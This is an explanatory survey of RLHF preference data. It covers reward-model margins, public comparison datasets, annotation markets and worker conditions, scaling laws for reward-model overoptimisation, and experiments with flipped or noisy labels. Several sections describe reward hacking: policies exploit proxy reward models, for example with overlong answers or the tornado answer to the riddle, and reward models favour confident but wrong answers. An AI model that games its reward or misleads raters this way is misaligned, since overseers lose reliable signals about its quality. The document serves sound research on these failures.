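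The researchers expected any gain in reward-model accuracy to carry over to the policy, other things being equal. The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because benchmark accuracy did little to predict how good the trained models were. But the final Llama 2 chat model was good for its time. Human evaluators compared its largest version with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, which included no coding or reasoning tasks. They preferred Llama 2 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called it a tie 31.5% of the time.

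### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats a strong preference and a near tie alike. Touvron and colleagues added a margin m that depends on the annotator's grade:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The Llama 2 paper tests a large margin, with m equal to 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the strongest grade to the weakest, and a small one, with values a third as big. The margin makes training keep widening the gap between two scores until it is well above m. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the loss without a margin pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.27. For a "significantly better" pair with the large margin, the slope is 1 − σ(1 − 3), or 0.88. For an "unsure" pair, m is 0, so the slope is still 0.27.

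The margin also reduces the influence of wrong labels relative to right ones. At a score gap of 1, a wrong label normally produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as a right one. With a margin of 3, the ratio is only 1.1, which makes sense if annotators are rarely wrong when they call an answer significantly better.

Adding a margin helped only a little, raising average accuracy on helpfulness pairs from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, which can cause trouble in reinforcement learning because some algorithms are sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

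Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta also filtered out pairs whose answers were too similar. For some prompts, annotators improved the preferred answer by editing it, which gave the reward model a third answer ranked above the two the language model had written.

### Anthropic's conversations and the other open datasets

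Meta started training its reward models on public comparisons while it waited for its own. The public datasets contained about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta bought, but two-thirds of them came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Where the preferences came from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | Paid annotators talking to versions of Llama 2 |
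| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | Users' votes on answers |
| OpenAI summaries | 176,625 | Paid annotators |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | Paid annotators talking to a model |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | Reddit users' votes on comments |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | Paid annotators trying to provoke a model |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | Synthetic pairs |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | Paid annotators comparing answers based on web searches |

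The figure for OpenAI's summaries is higher than the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues reported, presumably because the public release includes comparisons made for evaluation. Meta's examples were also longer, at about 800 tokens each, compared with about 250 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The datasets most like Meta's came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons, so their 166,000 comparisons came from only about 40,000 conversations.

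About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers kept workers whose writing was good and varied, expecting interesting writers to be good judges too. They did not check the labels, hoping that a large, diverse dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller one with more checking.

Workers made the same choice as the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, so some of the workers' errors must have been random enough to average out in training.

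Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. The reward model scored a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, so neither resembled the training data, but the mistake is what one would expect from a model trained on the preferences of people who didn't check facts.

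The harmlessness data had a different problem. To explore the model's weaknesses, workers tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply. The labels therefore identified what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. An early policy learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Correct labels could not have prevented this, because the data lacked good replies.

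Touvron and colleagues found that none of the open datasets made their reward models worse, and kept them in the mixture, hoping that variety would make the models harder to exploit. For the helpfulness model, they used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data. For the safety model, they used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and found that including the helpfulness data improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

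### Why comparisons age

A policy changes as it trains, so old comparisons become less useful for judging its answers. Suppose an early policy often claims that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Annotators reject the claim, the reward model learns to give it a low score, and the policy stops making it. The next version writes two answers that both mention scattering, but one gets a detail about wavelengths wrong. The old comparisons contain little about such details, so the reward model may not score the correct answer higher.

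Overoptimisation makes this worse. New answers are more likely than old ones to contain features that the reward model has wrongly learned to reward, and only people who see the new answers can correct these errors.

Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons with the latest versions of Llama 2 before each round of training because, they wrote, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without them. They cited earlier research for this claim and did not report how much accuracy fell.

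Data from Bai and colleagues show that pairs become harder to judge as the answers improve. Their final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between answers from an early model, 70% when that model used best-of-N sampling, and 67% when the answers came from newer models trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model had trained on data from all three sources, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that it was out of date.

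To test whether newer data helped, the researchers trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the early model and another using the same number drawn equally from the three sources. All other settings were the same. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. The advantage can't have come from the amount of data, but it may have come partly from greater variety. The workers had also probably improved by the time they labelled the newer answers.

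Old comparisons still have some value. Meta trained its final reward models on both early and late batches, and on public comparisons of answers by different models. But a developer that keeps improving a policy needs a steady supply of labels on the latest version's answers, so it can't buy them all at once. This affects how labels are bought and sold.

### Buying labels by the week

In Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post about the release, Lambert estimated that Meta's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates. That is about $18 per comparison, so the further 1.2 million comparisons needed for one more point of accuracy would have cost about $22 million.

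Developers can't always get good labels quickly, even when they have the money. In his textbook, Lambert describes a market in which suppliers can't organise enough skilled people to meet demand, and they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Developers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. If a team's model won't be ready in time, the team often can't postpone, because the supplier has planned its workforce around the contract. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

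His example is a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. At $18 per comparison, it would buy about 28,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than Meta collected in its third week. Before work starts, the two sides agree on long instructions that cover difficult cases. They use the first weeks to find out where annotators have misunderstood them, and the developer throws away more of the early batches than of the later ones. The aim is for the new data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

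The developer needs its whole training process ready before the first delivery, since it can only tell the supplier what is wrong with a batch after training on it. A team that is still building its software in week three gives feedback too late, and meanwhile the comparisons go out of date. An inexperienced team may spend the last weeks collecting judgements on answers from a model it already knows to be flawed. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

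Touvron and colleagues found that models performed markedly differently depending on which annotation company supplied the written answers used to train them. Outsiders can seldom compare suppliers because contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the few recent exceptions.

### Annotators' accounts of the work

Annotators describe conditions that make careful judgement difficult. AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour.

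The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The respondents included content moderators and people who rate search results, as well as people who compare chatbot answers. But Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports similar accounts from more than 30 data platform workers interviewed by the journalist Josh Dzieza. Nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

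In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist said that soon after she started evaluating outputs for a leading AI company, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Workers who ran over the limit lost their pay for that task, while the number of people on the project tripled. By contrast, OpenAI paid by the hour in 2020, which reduced the pressure to work quickly.

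Workers under the same time limit are likely to take the same shortcuts, such as favouring a confident tone, so buying more labels won't remove the resulting bias. High turnover is another problem, because annotators who leave take with them whatever they learned during calibration. The survey's respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year.

Some annotators also use AI to do their work. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, told Mint for *Job seekers find a new source of income* that it had caught contractors using AI to critique AI outputs. When this goes undetected, the developer pays for human judgement but gets AI labels.

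### The move to paid experts

As models improve, fewer people can judge their answers. It may take a cardiologist, for example, to notice that one of two fluent treatment plans is dangerous. Developers have increasingly turned to doctors, lawyers and scientists, who rank answers, write difficult questions and correct the model's attempts to answer them.

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes listings that offered up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for general reviewers. Infobae reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertised up to $180 for doctors in the United States but no more than $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

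Most of these figures are maximums, and workers often report earning less. An Italian lawyer quoted in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* said his legal assignments started at about $80 an hour. The same article describes a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3. A professional qualification does not guarantee better conditions either. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately for any reason, and a lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly treating workers, including lawyers and doctors, as independent contractors.

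An hour of a doctor's time at $180 costs as much as twelve hours at the survey's median wage. When ordinary annotators make independent errors, a majority vote among twelve of them may be better value. But if none of them can recognise a dangerous dose, they may all choose the more fluent answer.

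## Simulated annotators: how much each further comparison is worth

Ziegler and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more comparisons, but they trained each model only once. Measuring the benefit reliably would take many training runs, with people judging each run's outputs at several stages, which would cost far more than the training data.

Simulations with a gold reward model cost far less than experiments with human annotators. The gold model labels the comparisons that train a smaller reward model, the proxy, and later scores the answers that the proxy selects. Researchers can then change only the number of comparisons and measure how the scores change.

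### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A policy generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

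The proxy score and the gold score rise together at first. As optimisation continues, the gold score levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" out of ten candidate answers. Out of a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, which is the correct answer, so the gold model clearly makes mistakes too.

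Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a simple curve. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how soon the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and its predictions were then accurate up to N = 60,000.

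They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, optimisation can produce answers so long that further length no longer improves them.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other. Adding a KL penalty, as InstructGPT's developers did, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

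Methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, overoptimise in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores.

### New comparisons and repeated ones

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of a fixed size on different numbers of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

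Training on new comparisons reduced the reward model's loss much more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that scores both options equally has a Bradley–Terry loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same amount of training as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655.

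The researchers could not find a formula for the value of more data. α and β changed smoothly as the proxy grew, but the researchers conceded that the trends with data size were "not as cleanly described". Their results show that more comparisons help, but not whether the next 100,000 would be worth buying.

They did calculate what a developer might gain by collecting comparisons in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal steps, with fresh labels and a new reward model at each step. The final gold score is then higher by βd log k, provided α and β stay the same in every round. Other researchers have since simulated the process with four rounds of labelling by a gold model with 7 billion parameters (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025).

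Developers can also get more out of the comparisons they already have. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They gave each answer the lowest of its five scores, so an answer had to do well with all five proxies to be chosen. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation, even after mislabelling 25% of the comparisons. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Ensembles also helped with datasets of different sizes, so they complement new comparisons.

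### Why the returns should diminish

Four years after Gao and colleagues, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula that includes the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the furthest the policy may move from its starting point, the gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

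In this reasoning, training is like picking the best of many random draws. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less than the one before.

In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, there is a huge stock of possible answers. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any given answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy has the labels for M pairs, which someone chose without knowing the rewards, and it must pick an answer that suits the prompt. Its average gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is then at most

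s√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

The first half limits what a policy can gain by moving a distance K. A standard inequality relates averages under two policies. For any positive number t, the new policy's average gain multiplied by t is at most K plus log E, where E is the average of e^(t × gain) under the old policy. The old policy picks without regard to reward, so its gains are normally distributed and log E is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

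gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2

This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/s, which gives the tightest limit, s√(2K). This explains why quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence.

The second half limits what a policy can learn from M comparisons. These comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and since the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other answer. On average, at most 2pM of the labelled answers suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best of them or an unlabelled answer of average quality. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most s√(2 log n) above the mean. Counting the unlabelled answer as one more option, the policy's expected reward is therefore at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

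With a large budget of comparisons, a policy can achieve at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper limit. A developer with M comparisons can take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which ranks them completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent. In a real reward model, a label on one pair also affects the scores of similar answers. Aouad and colleagues use p to represent this kind of generalisation, but they call it a stylised measure. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect diminishing returns of this shape, but it doesn't set a strict limit for real networks. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks follow the formula.

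### What a hundredfold increase buys

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and is considering expanding to a million. The square root of log M rises from 3.03 to 3.72, so the predicted ceiling rises by about 22%. At the $18 per comparison implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, the first 10,000 would cost $180,000 and the other 990,000 nearly $18 million.

The 22% figure leaves out the constants in the formula. If only one labelled answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, the relevant quantity is log(pM), which doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and the ceiling rises by 41%. In both cases, each further comparison adds much less as the dataset grows. By the simple formula, one more comparison adds about 120 times as much to a dataset of 10,000 as to a dataset of a million.

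In the formula, the gain depends on the smaller of K and log(pM), so the KL budget K should grow at the same rate as log M. If K is smaller than log(pM), the policy stays too close to its starting point to use everything in the labels. Raising K past that point adds no further gain, and optimisation starts to select answers that an imperfect proxy wrongly scores highly. A hundredfold increase in comparisons raises log M by about 4.6, which justifies raising K by the same amount. In best-of-N sampling, where K is close to log N − 1, this means picking from a hundred times as many answers.

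The theory does not explain why quality falls beyond this point. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected reward given the labels, and optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers true quality on average. Real proxies do not meet this standard, so a developer still has to measure where quality peaks.

### A test with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues'. Aouad's team took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, drew 600 answers to each from a single language model, and arranged each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They trained ten proxies at each of three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

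They then used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. A developer can't find this peak without asking people to judge the answers, so the results describe optimisation that stops at exactly the right point.

The researchers fitted four curves, each with two adjustable constants, to the peaks. R² is the share of the variation between the ten proxies that a curve accounts for.

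| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √log M | R² for log M | R² for √M | R² for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The "reweighting" method raises the probability of answers with high proxy scores instead of picking only the highest-scoring one. It approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it gave almost the same results as best-of-N.

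The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it distinguishes much less clearly between √log M and log M. Under log M, every doubling of the data would add the same amount. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not significant with noiseless or noisy labels, and log M had a slightly higher R² with noisy labels.

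A developer can mostly ignore this uncertainty, because the two curves are similar and both predict that tens of millions more comparisons would add less than the first 300,000 did. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M predicts that a further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add 74% of the gain between those points, and √log M predicts 59%.

Every prompt in this experiment came with 300 pairs, so the dataset grew only when prompts were added. The smallest dataset covered two prompts. The curve therefore does not show the effect of collecting more pairs for the same prompts, which would probably bring lower returns. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that adding more varied prompts improved their reward models more than adding more answers to each prompt.

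### Noisy labels and real annotators

In the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless values. The curve kept its shape but fitted less well, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

This kind of noise does less damage than one might expect from errors in a third of the labels, because the formula produces most errors on pairs whose answers are almost equally good, where a wrong label matters least. The errors were also independent, so they could average out. The theory predicts the same growth with noisy labels, but the gain it guarantees depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences in reward. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out and the predicted curve appears clearly.

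In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether simulated labels are realistic by training some policies on human labels and others on simulated ones. In their main simulation, thirteen annotators built from different language models and prompts labelled the pairs, and the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Policies trained on either kind of label improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. The training methods also ranked in almost the same order with both kinds of label.

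Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimisation when they used a single GPT-4 annotator without added noise. Yet GPT-4 matched the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. A simulation can therefore agree with people on individual pairs and still misrepresent training. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people's inconsistency makes reward models worse and so contributes to overoptimisation. If so, the noisy runs in Aouad and colleagues' experiment are a better guide to practice than the noiseless ones, even though the noisy runs had lower R² values.

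Randomly flipping labels does not reproduce the errors that annotators share. Gao and colleagues name the absence of these errors as the main limitation of their work. A gold model's labels match its own scores by construction, while people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### From selecting answers to training a policy

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged language model had already written, and did not train a policy. They list policy training and human preferences among the next things to test.

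Hou and colleagues compared best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Best-of-N scores rose considerably as N grew, but reinforcement learning with the same number of sampled answers per prompt improved the policy much less. Most of that improvement came early in training. After that, extra data kept raising reward-model scores but did little to improve benchmark results. The researchers suggest that inaccurate reward models or the training methods may be responsible.

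In Gao and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N. The two experiments used different models and measured quality differently, so it is still uncertain how much of a best-of-N gain remains after policy training.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The theory also assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Developers can do better by using the current reward model to find pairs whose labels would be informative. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) showed that this greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed to reach a given level of performance.

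Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) combined this idea with policy training in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotator. For each prompt, a policy with 9 billion parameters wrote sixteen answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model being trained each predicted which answer in every possible pair would win, and the annotator labelled the pair on which their predictions varied most. After every 64 labels, the researchers updated both the reward model being trained and the policy, so the next answers came from the improved policy.

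One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The networks' predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so a label would establish which answer is better.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method produced a policy that performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The ordinary method collected all its answers from the starting policy, so part of the tenfold reduction came from labelling answers from more recent versions of the policy, and the rest from choosing pairs well. It is hard to get the same benefit by buying more labels, because under the √log M formula, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11%.

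Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million comparisons collected this way would be as useful as a billion ordinary ones. They extrapolate this thousandfold reduction from curves that end at about 200,000 comparisons. The same simulated annotator supplied the labels and judged the final answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction would remain with human annotators.

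## Deliberately mislabelled data: how label errors reach a model's outputs

Researchers can also use simulations to study labelling errors in isolation. They keep the prompts and answers fixed, change some of the labels, and measure the effects on the reward model and the policy.

### Flipping labels at random

The simplest experiment swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) with four public datasets: Anthropic's comparisons, users' votes from a chatbot arena, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, and the safety-focused SafeRLHF. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy.

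These percentages are less impressive than they look, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy falls to 66.5% if it keeps 95% of that accuracy, but to about 55% if it keeps 79%, which is hardly better than guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. Larger networks can memorise wrong labels more easily, although the chat version of the same model kept 93%.

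A short calculation explains why random flips do so little damage at first. Suppose a share q of annotators choose the better answer, and a researcher then flips a share p of the labels. The better answer now wins with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and its lead over an even split is

(1 − 2p)(q − ½)

Flipping a fraction p of the labels at random weakens the preference but can't reverse it unless p is more than a half. If 90% of annotators choose the better answer, flipping 30% of the labels reduces that answer's share to 66%. The reward model then learns a gap of about 0.66 between the two answers' scores instead of 2.2, and the better answer still scores higher.

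Shen and colleagues also found that their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. On UltraFeedback, this improved calibration because the original reward model had been overconfident. With 30% of labels flipped, the average difference between predicted confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

A weaker preference takes more labels to detect. The precision of an average improves with the square root of the number of labels, so the same precision requires about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

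| Share of labels flipped | Lead that remains | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The last column applies to pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split, and the increase is larger when they are nearly unanimous. In either case, a developer can make up for 10% random errors with a modestly larger dataset, but at 40%, offsetting each additional error takes much more data.

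Even with the original labels, more data did not always help. On SafeRLHF, where larger datasets helped most, doubling the data improved accuracy on held-out comparisons by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, depending on the model. But on RewardBench, larger datasets often did not improve the reward model and sometimes made it worse. SafeRLHF was the best dataset for the safety questions at every size, and training on 10,000 of its comparisons worked better than training on 140,000 of Anthropic's.

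### When a plain classifier does better

Flipping labels at random makes errors equally likely on easy and hard pairs, but people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Sun and colleagues simulated this with a gold reward model. The chance of a correct label was σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in quality between the answers and β measures how reliable the annotator is. They varied β to produce error rates from 5% to 38% in sets of 40,000 comparisons.

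The researchers compared Bradley–Terry training with a plain classifier, which is given one answer at a time, without the answer it was compared with, and predicts whether it won or lost. The classifier's estimate of how likely an answer is to win serves as the reward. The researchers tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers.

Bradley–Terry training did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and they did better at the higher error rates. In a separate test with β fixed at 1 and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers did better at every dataset size.

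Sun and colleagues don't explain why the ranking changes. One possible reason is that Bradley–Terry training gives an answer more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, which is useful if the label is right but may be misleading if it is wrong. The result may also depend on the kind of reward model, because the researchers trained small models on a language model's fixed numerical representation of each answer, whereas most developers would retrain the language model itself.

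In their formula, the error rate depends on the annotators' reliability multiplied by the difference in quality between the answers. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Making the annotators twice as reliable would raise this to 77.8%, and so would showing them answers that differ twice as much in quality.

Sun and colleagues suggest increasing the differences between compared answers by pairing answers to different prompts. This improved their reward models considerably, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. A gold reward model can easily make such comparisons because it gives every answer a score. A person may find it much harder to decide whether a poem about goldfish is better than an explanation of why the sky is blue.

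### Finding wrong labels in a public dataset

Researchers who flip labels know which ones are wrong, but in a real dataset they have to find the errors. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the examples in a different order. They then calculated each pair's "preference strength", which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models.

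The preference strength was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so the reward models favoured the answer the annotator had rejected. A reward model's scores can contradict a label it was trained on because they also depend on many similar pairs. The preference strength was 9.16 for a pair in which one reply refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other offered it. It was almost zero for a pair in which both replies to a request for a running routine only asked the user for more detail.

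Wang and colleagues checked the method by having GPT-4 label a held-out set. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength.

The researchers then divided the training data into ten groups by preference strength and trained a reward model on each. Reward models trained on either of the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and the next two groups were almost useless. Flipping the labels in the lowest two groups made them useful. The highest group did not give the best reward model, because it was easy to fit using superficial patterns.

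Instead of flipping a doubtful label, developers can soften it. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a probability α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(r_w − r_l) − α log σ(r_l − r_w)

The loss is lowest when the score gap is log((1 − α)/α), which is about 2.2 for α = 0.1. The ordinary loss has no such minimum, so it keeps pushing the scores apart throughout training. Softening the labels also helped with the highest group, where it made the reward model learn superficial patterns more slowly.

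To see how these changes affected a policy, Wang and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but steadily with the reward models trained on flipped or softened labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies to be clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

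Correcting training labels can make a reward model look worse if the test data contain the same errors. On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model was more accurate than those trained on corrected labels. On GPT-4's labels, the ordinary model's accuracy fluctuated much more during training, and the corrected models did better overall. This may partly explain why accuracy usually fell when OpenAI's researchers removed weak labels from their summarisation data.

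The method flags labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, so it can find scattered mistakes but not a bias that most annotators share. It may also flag a minority's preferences as errors. Anthropic's dataset combines comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, two criteria that sometimes favour opposite answers, so some of the suspicious 25% may reflect this conflict.

Developers can also leave out doubtful pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept pairs whose answers differed clearly and consistently in reward. This improved both their reward models and the policies trained with them. The poor result from Wang and colleagues' highest group suggests that such filtering can be too strict if it keeps only the most obvious pairs.

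### What each further error costs a policy

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how label errors affect a policy's outputs. The researchers used DPO, so the errors did not pass through a separate reward model. The policy had 770 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled its answers. The researchers then introduced errors into these labels at rates from 5% to 50%.

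The win rate is how often the gold reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the untrained one's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but with completely random labels it became worse than before training.

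This matches the calculation for random flips, in which the number of labels needed for the same precision rises steeply once more than 40% are flipped. The result should also concern developers, because the researchers cite earlier work that classed between 20% and 40% of preference labels as wrong. That work counted disagreement with experts or other annotators as error, though, and some of that disagreement was surely a difference in taste.

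Gao, Alon and Metzler compared uniform random label flips with two kinds of error that are more common when the two answers are close in quality. In one, the chance of an error followed a logistic function of the difference in quality. In the other, they added random noise to each answer's score. At the same error rate, they found no significant difference between the three, although one would expect errors on close pairs to do less harm.

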